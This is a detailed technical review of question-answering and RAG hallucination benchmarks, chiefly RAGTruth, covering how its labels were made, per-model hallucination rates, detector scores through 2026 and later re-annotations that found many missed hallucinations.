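Earlier question-answering datasets can reward a correct answer drawn from parametric knowledge even when the text does not support it. For example, a TriviaQA question asks which 1961 film was inspired by a wartime campaign in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*, but Joshi and colleagues point out that a document might describe it as a 1961 war film without mentioning the campaign. A system that learned the connection in training would still get full marks. Their check of the evidence suggests that this could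 happen with 20% to 25% of TriviaQA's questions.

A system can also get credit for a lucky guess. For example, one DROP question asks whether Charles travelled first to Castile or to Barcelona, and a system that ignores the passage has an even chance of being right.

The other situation is a false sentence in a long answer. The kettle response correctly gave 24 months, but it also got the postage wrong and invented a repair time. A program that looks for "24 months" anywhere in the response would accept it. Word-overlap F1 would give it a low score, but would give much the same score to an equally long response whose added details were all true.

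Human judges can miss such sentences too if their task is only to find the answer. When Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the answers that exact match had rejected, they judged long ones only on the part that contained the answer. They looked more closely at 86 InstructGPT answers that people had judged incorrect and found unattributable information in 47. InstructGPT tended to write long statements with extra details, which gave it more chances to invent something. When InstructGPT was used as the judge and given the reference answers, it accepted 30 of these answers as correct, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

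Among these datasets, HotpotQA comes closest to testing whether the source text supports an answer. A system can name the sentences it relied on, and a program compares them with the sentences the crowdworkers marked. This is possible because the answers are short and the evidence for each is known in advance. Annotators cannot mark evidence in advance for every claim a model might make in a long response, so each response has to be checked against the source text.

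### Passages that contradict what a model remembers

When a passage contains the right answer, a model can give a grounded answer from memory without using the passage. Such a model could fail on a passage with unfamiliar facts. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by changing the passages. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage. The grounded answer is then "Taiwan", but a model that relies on memory still answers "Germany".

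They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. After the change, they counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute answer (p_s) or something else. The memorization ratio is the original answers' share of the first two groups:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gave 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others, its ratio would be 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 others, though many such answers are also errors. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these other answers from this kind of substitution, and nearly half were names or numbers that did not appear in the passage.

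The main model was T5, trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, it returned to the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

The ratio was much higher when the model had seen the answers in training. For the model trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on questions from the training data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Larger models also relied more on memory. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

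The behaviour came partly from training. Models trained with irrelevant passages learned to ignore passages, while those trained with passages that always held the answer learned to rely on them. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio on familiar questions to below 3%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions from outside the training data by four to seven percentage points.

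Automatic substitution produces some awkward text. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. It can also produce absurd claims that a sensible reader would doubt. When the researchers replaced numbers or dates with names, the model kept the original answer to familiar questions at least 83% of the time. They note that keeping the original answer could protect a system against planted misinformation, although it would count as a failure on a grounding benchmark.

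*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls entity substitution the most popular way to test conflicts with parametric knowledge, but warns that a changed passage may not conflict with a model's knowledge if the model did not know the original fact. This may partly explain the 1.5% ratio on unfamiliar answers, because a model that has not learned an answer has little to draw on except the passage.

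A follow-up study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found much less reliance on memory. It tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a system that reads many passages together, and changed the answer in all of them. When FiD had also been trained on several passages per question, its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The earlier result was therefore partly due to training a model on one retrieved passage at a time.

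These older figures describe models that researchers trained for a particular dataset, and current general-purpose models could behave quite differently. Altering the source text is still useful because it can show whether an answer comes from the text or from the model's memory. When an unaltered text states a well-known fact, both lead to the same answer.

### What the newer benchmarks inherit

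RAGTruth takes its question-answering items from MS MARCO. HaluEval, a collection in which a language model wrote false answers on request, takes its question-answering items from HotpotQA. TRIVIA+ draws on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, DROP and a medical dataset called CovidQA. These benchmarks add new responses and labels, but their questions and source texts have the same characteristics as those in the older datasets.

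Many of the texts are short. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports an average of 344 characters for HaluEval's question-answering items and about 1,300 for RAGTruth's, a few paragraphs at most. TRIVIA+ averages 9,300 characters, but half of its texts have 2,800 or fewer. Good results on the shorter sets are weak evidence that a detector could find a contradiction in a long contract.

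Earlier datasets also tend to cover popular topics. SQuAD draws its articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, ranked by the links between articles. DROP relies heavily on history articles and summaries of American football games, because these contain many numbers. In a sample of TriviaQA questions, 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Search queries are more varied, but they still favour subjects that people look up on the public web over those in a company's internal documents.

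Models have probably seen much of the source text of earlier question-answering datasets in training. SQuAD, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and DROP all test reading with passages from Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the required source for their test of parametric knowledge because, they write, it is "widely assumed" to be a significant part of every large language model's training data. The four datasets have also been public for years, so a model may have seen their questions together with the reference answers.

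This contamination can inflate scores on the older tests, since a model may recall the reference answer. On a hallucination benchmark, a model that already knows the subject may contradict the source text less often, because what it learned in training matches the text. But it may also add more true details that the text lacks, which count as baseless information. Its hallucination rate on familiar topics could therefore be higher or lower than on private documents.

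Similarly, a detector may accept a claim because it matches facts in the detector's training data, without finding support in the source text. The FACTS benchmarks keep some of their prompts private, which prevents models from training on those prompts, but models may still have learned about the same subjects from other data.

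## How RAGTruth was built and what it found

Only a third of RAGTruth is question answering, and the rest is descriptions of businesses and summaries of news articles. Niu and colleagues, from the news company NewsBreak and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, presented RAGTruth at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Most earlier datasets for testing hallucination detectors contained errors that researchers had deliberately provoked, for instance with prompts that contradict common knowledge. Niu and colleagues wanted the errors that models make in ordinary use, so they gave models plain prompts and paid people to find the mistakes.

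### Source texts and responses

For question answering, RAGTruth drew questions at random from MS MARCO's training set and kept 989 about daily life. It used only three passages per question to make the annotators' work easier. In the prompt, RAGTruth instructed the models to base their answers strictly on these passages.

For the second task, data-to-text writing, RAGTruth used 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses from a dataset that the review site Yelp publishes. Each record lists facts such as whether the business takes reservations or has Wi-Fi, and includes up to three customer reviews. The models had to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words using only the record.

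The third task was to summarise 943 news articles, 628 from a well-known set of CNN and Daily Mail stories and 315 from more recent news. A summary could be up to a quarter of the article's length, with a maximum of 200 words. Unlike the other two prompts, this one had no instruction to keep to the source text. The annotators still counted unsupported additions as hallucinations, even if they were true.

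The source texts average 381 words, and the longest has 1,749. (Niu and colleagues give no unit, but the figures fit word counts.) Even the longest is about 2,300 tokens, less than the average for FACTS Grounding.

Six models from 2023 each wrote one response to every source text, for a total of 17,790 responses. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in their June 2023 versions. The others were Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits.

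### How people labelled the responses

Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor and paid them $25 an hour. All were proficient in English and had a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field. The labelling software showed them a source text together with the six responses to it. They marked every hallucinated span and assigned it to one of four categories, which divide both conflicts and baseless information into evident and subtle cases:

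| Category | Source text | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road. | A team airlifted 500 injured people. |
| Subtle conflict | It is hard to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeaway. | The restaurant offers takeaway and delivery. |
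| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises the happy hour. | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

An evident conflict is a direct, easily checked contradiction, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often by replacing a word with one that has different implications. Evident baseless information is an invented detail, while subtle baseless information adds an inference, an assumption or a sentiment to the source text. The line between evident and subtle depends on judgement. The invented happy-hour times in the table count as subtle, though they look at least as blatant as the invented delivery service.

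In the ultrasound item, a user asks how to prepare for the scan. According to one passage, the time for good 3D pictures is weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response advises waiting until at least week 17 to learn the baby's sex, which the passage supports. It then recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked those words as an evident conflict, citing the passage's statement about the best pictures. Both numbers appear in the passage, so a program that only looked for the response's numbers in the source would miss the error.

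Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level. Responses whose labels differed considerably went to a third review. Niu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated span-level agreement or how large a difference triggered a third review.

### Claims that may be true and fields left blank

The annotators applied the strict rule about outside knowledge. Two tags mark disputed spans, so users who prefer the looser rule can leave them out.

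The tag *implicit_true* marks information that is not in the source text but may be true, such as the name of a local officer or a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. It applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans, or 13.5%. The share is much higher in question answering (28.9%) than in data-to-text writing (9.8%) or summaries (8.4%). Niu and colleagues count these spans as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong and because models in RAG systems are usually instructed not to add facts of their own.

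The labels measure whether responses are grounded when these spans are included. Excluding the spans brings the labels closer to a measure of whether responses are true, but only a rough one, because the tag does not mean that anyone confirmed the claim.

The tag *due_to_null* marks errors caused by blank fields in the Yelp records. If the Wi-Fi field is "null", the record does not show whether the restaurant has Wi-Fi, but some models treated null as "no" and wrote that it had none. The annotators labelled such statements as evident baseless information, since the records normally use "False" or "No" for a real negative. The tag applies to 1,642 spans, all in data-to-text writing, and these make up 17.7% of the labelled spans in that task.

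When spans that come from blank fields are left out, GPT-4 has fewer than half as many hallucinated spans in data-to-text writing as OpenAI's other model, GPT-3.5-turbo (145 compared with 315). The full totals are much closer, at 354 and 384, because blank fields account for 209 of GPT-4's spans and 69 of GPT-3.5-turbo's. The published prompt for detectors explains that null means "unknown", but the prompt for the models that wrote the overviews does not. The number of these spans therefore partly measures whether a model guessed the annotators' convention.

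If no span has both tags, leaving out both kinds would remove a quarter of all spans. The share of responses with a hallucination would probably fall by less, because a response with any other marked span would still count as having one.

### How often the six models hallucinated

The annotators found at least one hallucination in 7,664 responses, or 43.1%. The rate was 29.1% for question answering, 29.8% for summaries and 68.6% for data-to-text writing, which also accounts for 65% of the spans. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the data-to-text errors to the format of the records, and especially to times and attributes that the models misread. Their counts give these rates for each model:

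| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |

The first figure for GPT-4 is based on 42 hallucinated answers. Niu and colleagues' table lists 48, but its row and column totals both imply 42. A count of 42 is also consistent with the 4.4% rate in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses a slightly smaller set of answers.

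GPT-4 produced the fewest hallucinated spans, 485 against 533 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but GPT-3.5-turbo had slightly fewer responses with a hallucination (401 against 406). Niu and colleagues' description of GPT-4 as the model that hallucinated least often is therefore true of spans but not of responses. The larger Llama models did better in question answering and summaries, but the middle-sized one did worst in data-to-text writing.

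Models added baseless information much more often than they contradicted the source, especially in question answering, where they worked from three short passages. These rates describe models from 2023 and are not estimates for current ones.

Longer responses contained more hallucinations, but the effect of source length was less clear. Niu and colleagues removed the shortest and longest 5% of source texts and divided the rest of each task into three equal groups by length. For summaries, the average number of hallucinated spans per response rose from 0.29 for the shortest articles to 0.36 for the middle group and 0.44 for the longest. It stayed near 0.5 for question answering and 1.5 for data-to-text writing. They suggest that the source texts for those two tasks have more structure, so extra length doesn't make them much harder to understand.

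However, the word limit for summaries rose with article length, from 44 to 92 words for the group with the shortest articles to 146 to 200 words for the group with the longest. The number of hallucinations therefore grew more slowly than the word limit, and the rise could simply reflect longer summaries.

The same problem affects the comparison of older and recent news. Hallucinations appeared in 27.6% of the summaries of recent news and 30.9% of the CNN and Daily Mail ones, even though models are less likely to have seen the recent articles in training. Niu and colleagues suggest that this is because the recent articles are shorter, at 369 words on average against 648. But their summaries are also shorter, at 89 words against 124, and have slightly more hallucinated spans per hundred words, about 0.36 compared with 0.32.

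In question answering and summaries, hallucinations were more likely towards the end of a response. The business overviews had relatively more of them in the first half, where the models often got attributes of the business wrong.

### The original detector experiment

To test detectors, Niu and colleagues chose 150 source texts at random from each task and held them out. These 450 items have 2,700 responses, and the other 15,090 responses were available for training. They compared four approaches:

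- A prompt asked GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4-turbo to list the hallucinated spans in a response.
- SelfCheckGPT obtained three more responses from the model that had written the original, and GPT-3.5-turbo checked whether they were consistent with it.
- LMvLM had one language model cross-examine another to bring out inconsistencies.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model for a particular task, taught Llama-2-13B to produce the annotators' spans.

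Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report figures that put the number of hallucinated responses in the test set at 943. A detector that flagged every response would therefore have a precision of 34.9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 51.8%, which gives a baseline for the results:

| Detector | Precision by response | Recall by response | F1 by response | F1 by span |
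|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every response | 34.9% | 100% | 51.8% | – |
| LMvLM | 36.2% | 77.8% | 49.4% | – |
| Prompted GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% | 12.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7% | 71.9% | 58.8% | – |
| Prompted GPT-4-turbo | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% | 52.7% |

LMvLM did worse than the baseline, and prompted GPT-3.5-turbo barely beat it. GPT-4-turbo caught nearly all the responses with hallucinations, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1,970 of the 2,700 responses, more than half of them wrongly according to the labels. Its scores on data-to-text writing imply that it flagged every response in that task.

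Llama-2-13B was generally a much weaker model than GPT-4-turbo, so its lead shows how much the training examples helped. It learned from them what these annotators count as a hallucination, which a short prompt cannot fully convey. It still found only 54.9% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. All the detectors that marked spans found evident hallucinations more easily than subtle ones.

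The test set also has a lower hallucination rate than the training data, at 34.9% against 44.5%. The gap is widest in question answering, where figures in *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) imply rates of about 18% in the test set and about 31% in the training data. Random selection would rarely produce a difference that large. Missing labels are one possible explanation. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which introduced RT4CHART, reports that re-annotating 408 test responses raised the number of hallucination spans from 86 to 865. If the original labels were incomplete, some of GPT-4-turbo's apparent false alarms were real hallucinations.

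### How span scoring works

RAGTruth's span scores count shared characters, as in the kettle example. Dong and colleagues write this as a formula. If H is the set of character positions that the annotators marked and D the set that the detector marked, then:

precision = |D ∩ H| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ H| / |H|

The marked span in the ultrasound response, from "between" to "pictures", has 58 characters including spaces. Two imaginary detectors could both find the error and get quite different scores:

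| Detector marks | Characters marked | Overlap | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 and 32 weeks" | 15 | 15 | 100% | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Everything from "For 3D ultrasounds" to "pictures" | 103 | 58 | 56.3% | 100% | 72.0% |

The first detector marks exactly the words that are wrong, but it gets the lower score because the annotators marked a longer phrase. Span scores therefore partly measure whether a detector has learned where annotators tend to start and end a span.

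The scores also give long spans more weight, because the characters from all responses go into one calculation. Missing a four-digit year lowers a detector's score far less than missing the ultrasound span, although each is one error. Span lengths vary a lot. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a median of 5 words and a mean of 9.4, with 10.5% of spans only one word long and 9.2% longer than 20 words.

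Hallucinated text is also rare, so a detector that marks too much will have low precision. Yamada and Arase (2026) calculated in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* that it makes up 5.4% of the characters in the question-answering test responses and 2.9% in the summaries. A detector that marked every character of the answers would get an F1 of about 10%, compared with 12.1% for prompted GPT-3.5-turbo on the same task.

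### Using a detector to choose between responses

Niu and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuned detector could reduce hallucinations in the responses users see. For each of the 450 test items, they took responses from two models with similar hallucination rates and used the detector to choose one. Under the first rule, it chose the response with fewer detected spans, with ties broken at random. Under the second, stricter rule, it could only choose a response with no detected spans, so some items had no answer.

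| Pair of models | Random choice | Fewer detected spans | No detected spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | 52.4% hallucinated | 41.1% | 19.3% (328 of 450 items answered) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | 9.8% hallucinated | 5.6% | 4.8% (448 of 450 items answered) |

For the weaker pair, the strict rule cut the hallucination rate by 63%, but it left 122 items unanswered. Those items were probably harder than average, so part of the improvement comes from dropping them. The first rule leaves no items unanswered, so it gives a fairer comparison. It cut the rate by 22% for the weaker pair and 43% for the stronger one, although the 43% cut is only about 19 responses.

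The detector was trained on other responses from the same four models, which may have made detection easier. The experiment also did not measure whether the chosen responses were useful, so a refusal to answer could be chosen over a helpful response with a small mistake.

Mulakkayala and colleagues studied what else a system could do with a flagged response. They took 916 test responses that a detector had flagged, split them into claims and had a model check each claim against the source text. They then tried deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with source text and having a model rewrite them. Deletion removed the most hallucinations according to three judge models, but it kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. Deletion lowered the share of responses with a hallucination by 39 percentage points according to one judge but only four according to another. The process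 also edited 83.5% of the flagged responses that the human annotators had considered free of hallucinations.

### The best detector scores in 2026

Researchers still use RAGTruth to compare hallucination detectors. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) write in *CORTEX* that they know of no other public RAG dataset with human hallucination labels precise enough to test detectors word by word. Scores have risen since 2024, and SOPO, which Dong and colleagues trained, has the highest span score.

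SOPO is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. It learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded its attempts according to their span F1 score. On difficult examples, SOPO kept scoring zero and so had nothing to learn from. Dong and colleagues therefore gave a larger model access to the human labels. After a poor attempt, the larger model could point to the first faulty step in SOPO's reasoning and ask a guiding question without revealing the answer. SOPO then tried again, with up to six attempts in all. In the test, it had one attempt and no help.

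SOPO's F1 was 63.3% for detecting hallucinated spans and 84.8% for detecting responses that contain hallucinations. A version trained only on examples scored 58.7% and 84.7%, so the extra training mainly helped the model locate hallucinations within a response.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, took a different approach to the shortage of labelled data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on RAGTruth to detect hallucinations. They then trained a second copy of the original model to write hallucinations that the detector often missed, and trained the detector on those. To avoid rewarding correct answers, they rewarded the second model only if its response either omitted the known correct answer or included names that were not in the question or the source text.

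Their overall score of 80.5% looks lower than SOPO's 84.8%, but the two figures combine the tasks differently. Yang and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of the three tasks. Dong and colleagues pooled the verdicts on all 2,700 responses before they calculated F1, as Niu and colleagues had. Pooling gives higher scores because most of the hallucinated responses are in data-to-text writing, where detectors do best. The published precision and recall for each task make it possible to calculate both versions:

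| Detector | Response F1, pooled | Response F1, average of tasks | Span F1, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B (2024) | 78.7% | 71.8% | 52.7% |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 83.9% | 78.0% | – |
| LettuceDetect-Large (2025) | 79.2% | 72.8% | 58.9% |
| Hallucination Self-Play (2026) | about 85.2% | 80.5% | – |
| SOPO (2026) | 84.8% | 78.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | about 79.1% | 74.5% | – |
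| o3, prompted to reason first | – | – | 51.8% |
| GPT-5, prompted to reason first | – | – | 42.9% |

On either basis, Hallucination Self-Play scores slightly higher than SOPO at classifying whole responses. RAG-HAT, a detector trained partly on explanations written by GPT-4-turbo, was already within about a point of both on the pooled measure in 2024, so progress on whole responses has been slow since.

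The ranking is different for question answering alone. LettuceDetect-Large, which classifies each word and has only 0.4 billion parameters, has a span F1 of 64.4%, just above SOPO's 63.9%. At the response level, Dong and colleagues list a 2025 detector called Grounded in Context at 90.1%, far above Hallucination Self-Play's 77.4%. However, Grounded in Context scores only 72.2% on data-to-text writing. Its overall figure in their table is consistent with an average over tasks rather than a pooled score.

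Prompted models have improved at judging whole responses. GPT-4-turbo trailed the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B by 15 points, but GPT-4o roughly matched it. Prompted models are still weak at marking the hallucinated spans, where GPT-5 and o3 both scored below the same Llama model from 2024. GPT-5 found 71.1% of the hallucinated characters, but only 30.7% of the characters it marked were in the annotators' spans. Some of that gap may be due to GPT-5 marking longer spans or annotators missing hallucinations, rather than to poor judgement. GPT-5 and o3 are more than a year old, so newer models could do better.

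*SIRIN* (2026) compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned one by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen grounded one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4-mini, without training on RAGTruth, scored between 82.0% and 88.8% on the three tasks, while a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored between 91.8% and 93.5%.

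CORTEX runs an open model on the same answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and a small classifier then classifies each token using the change in the model's internal representation of it. The idea is that the passages should affect supported tokens more than hallucinated ones. Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX only on question answering and did not report F1, so its results are not in the table. Their main measure was average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. With its best underlying model, CORTEX reached 59.4% for individual tokens, compared with 45.8% for the next-best method.

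Small differences between the leading detectors may be due to chance. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Four runs scored between 77.5% and 79.6% by response, and the fifth failed and scored 41.4%. Dong and colleagues ran SOPO ten times on the test set, averaging 84.65% by response, but did not repeat the training. Hallucination Self-Play leads SOPO by less than half a point on the pooled measure, which is smaller than the 2.1-point spread among the four successful Llama runs. High scores on RAGTruth also may not carry over to other data. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, the F1 of one type of detector fell from about 62% on RAGTruth to 53% on TRIVIA+.

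## How accurate RAGTruth's labels are

A detector loses points on RAGTruth when it finds an error that the annotators missed. Two groups have since relabelled parts of the test set. One marked about three times as many hallucinated spans as the original annotators, and the other about ten times as many. Some of the new spans are clear errors that the original annotators missed. Whether the others count as hallucinations depends on how strictly a reader judges support.

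### What annotator agreement shows

Two people labelled each response, and Niu and colleagues report that they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. Two people who flagged responses at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

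Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Estimating it for RAGTruth requires an assumption about how often each annotator flagged a response. If both did so at the rate in the final labels, 43.1%, then by chance they would both flag 18.6% of responses and both pass 32.4%:

p_e = 0.431² + 0.569² = 0.510

κ = (0.918 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.83

The result hardly changes if one annotator flagged 39% of responses and the other 47%. Agreement of 0.83 is high by the usual standards, so the annotators were applying much the same rules.

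However, agreement cannot reveal errors that both annotators missed. Suppose that 45 of 100 responses contain an obvious error, 35 contain none, and 20 contain a subtle error that each annotator notices only one time in ten. The annotators disagree on about four of the subtle errors and both miss about 16. They agree on 96% of the responses and kappa is 0.93, yet neither annotator labeled the error in a quarter of the responses that contain one.

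If the two annotators missed errors independently, we can use their disagreements to estimate how many errors both missed. Under the same assumption about rates, both annotators flagged the same 39.0% of RAGTruth's responses, and each flagged another 4.1% alone, so each caught about 90% of what the other caught. If neither raised false alarms, both would have missed a hallucination in only about 0.4% of responses, or about 80 of the 17,790. The re-annotations found far more than that. Either some errors are hard for everyone to notice, or the new annotators used a different standard.

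### The two re-annotations

RAGTruth++ covers 408 test responses from question answering and summarisation. The data come from *ragtruth-plus-plus*, which the company Blue Guardrails uploaded to the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2025. Yu and colleagues describe the procedure as "independent dual-annotator review", meaning that two people checked each response separately. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five responses to about two per response. Yu and colleagues do not describe the annotators' instructions, so a different definition of support could explain part of the increase.

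Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 of the 2,700 test responses, across all three tasks, and released the result in March 2026 as RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first flagged 1,546 responses (58%) because its judgement differed from the original labels. Two authors then reviewed each flagged response independently and discussed their disagreements, which left fewer than 0.5% in dispute.

They kept the original labels for the other 1,129 responses. They checked a random sample of 70 and found more than 98% of the labels correct, so at most one was wrong. With a sample that small, the error rate among the 1,129 could still be as high as about 8%.

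The reviewers found hallucinations in 676 responses that originally had none marked. The number of responses marked as hallucinated rose by a factor of 1.68, which implies an increase from about 35% to 59% of the test set. These figures also imply that only a few dozen responses lost their hallucination label.

The total number of spans rose to 3.1 times the original. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans into categories and gave an example of each main one:

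| Category | Added spans | Source text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (38.6%) | Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria. | Turkey is "a common route" to Syria for people joining a terrorist group. |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 (25.4%) | An illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. | It affected 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (17.5%) | To sue a magazine, a fraternity would need to establish damages. | The fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". |
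| Prior knowledge interference | 286 (8.1%) | The plaintiff is Joe Doe. | The plaintiff is John Doe. |
| Other | 366 (10.3%) | – | – |

"Prior knowledge interference" means that something the model learned in training probably replaced a detail in the source text. The model wrote "John Doe" instead of "Joe Doe" because "John Doe" is the familiar placeholder name.

### Missed errors or a stricter standard

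The claim about the illness is wrong under any definition of support, because it turns 100 sick people into 105. The original annotators probably just overlooked the error about the passengers, since they marked similar slips elsewhere. In an item that *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reproduces, for example, they marked "highest 75%" as an evident conflict with a passage that refers to the "lowest 75% or highest 25%". "John Doe" is also a clear case, since RAGTruth's definition of an evident conflict includes misspelled names.

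If the numeric and prior-knowledge categories consist mainly of such cases, about a third of the added spans are plain oversights. Adding only those would have increased the number of marked spans by roughly 70%, compared with the 210% that Yu and colleagues found.

The claim about Turkey is more debatable. Some readers would infer that the easiest way into a country is a common one, while others would object that the source text contains nothing about how many people use it. RAGTruth's rules are inconsistent about such inferences. Its definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details, insights, or sentiments", so an annotator who followed it should have marked the phrase. But Niu and colleagues' prompt for detectors defines baseless information as material "not substantiated by or inferred from" the source text, which seems to permit reasonable inferences.

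Generalizations and inferences make up 56% of the added spans, so more than half of the increase could depend on this question. Not all of these spans are debatable, though. For example, the response about the fraternity also says that not being a public figure would make it harder for the fraternity to sue, which reverses the source's reasoning.

The relabelling procedure may also have encouraged additions. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose labels changed. If both figures are correct, the reviewers changed the labels of every response the model flagged.

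Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result from a similar procedure in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They had four language models judge 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. Where a model disagreed with the human label, other model judges assessed its reasoning. People then reviewed the 344 claims for which a model had made an apparently sound case against the label, and concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases (34%), the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. RAGTruth-Enhance has no label for ambiguous cases, so its reviewers had to decide each one.

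Other work also suggests caution about labels that start from a model's judgement. *LEMON* (2026) examined hallucination spans that a language model had marked in RAGTruth's style and found that most of the errors were false alarms and that clear omissions were rare. Human review should remove many of the false alarms, but a reviewer who knows that a model has flagged a response may be more likely to find fault with it.

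*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, a 2025 paper, describes how annotators reviewed a language model's suggestions for DeFacto, a collection of labelled summaries. The number of marked errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, a much smaller increase than for RAGTruth. However, annotators had already corrected the DeFacto labels once before the model made its suggestions. Two people reviewed 150 of the examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

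Seo and colleagues reviewed 100 claims from RAGTruth, half labelled as supported and half as unsupported. After their review, 50 were supported, 43 unsupported and seven ambiguous, which gives little sign of missed hallucinations. But they had first removed claims that a reader could not understand without the rest of the response. In a separate test, that filter rejected 85 of 100 RAGTruth statements, the highest share for any of the 14 datasets, so the claims they reviewed were unusually clear.

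A sample of 50 supported claims could also easily miss the problem of unmarked hallucinations. Yu and colleagues found hallucinations in about 39% of the responses that originally had none marked. If a typical response has six sentences, an unmarked error in 8% of sentences would be enough to produce that figure, and only about four of the 50 claims would be mislabeled.

The two re-annotations also seem to differ in strictness. Yu and colleagues tested their detector, RT4CHART, on both. In RAGTruth-Enhance, 73.5% of the question-answering responses and 66.8% of the summaries that it flagged were labeled as containing hallucinations. In RAGTruth++, which has only those two tasks, the figure was 84.5% across both. When Yu and colleagues replaced RT4CHART's judge model with GLM-4.7, which flagged more responses, F1 rose on RAGTruth++ and fell on RAGTruth-Enhance. The most likely explanation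 is that Blue Guardrails' annotators marked doubtful claims more readily. The original labels clearly undercount hallucinations, but by how much depends on whose standard is used.

### Faulty passages and a wrong label

RAGTruth also has defects in its source texts. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (Wood and Forbes, 2024) lists two faulty passages and one wrong label. Wood and Forbes work for the company Acurai and were testing its software, which rewrites questions and passages before a model receives them.

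One passage, about reheating cooked chicken, jumps from "Step 1" to "tep 4". Another begins "No state minimum wage law", but according to a later sentence, 29 states have a minimum wage above the federal one. The opening words may be a stray map label or heading that a program picked up when it extracted the text from a web page.

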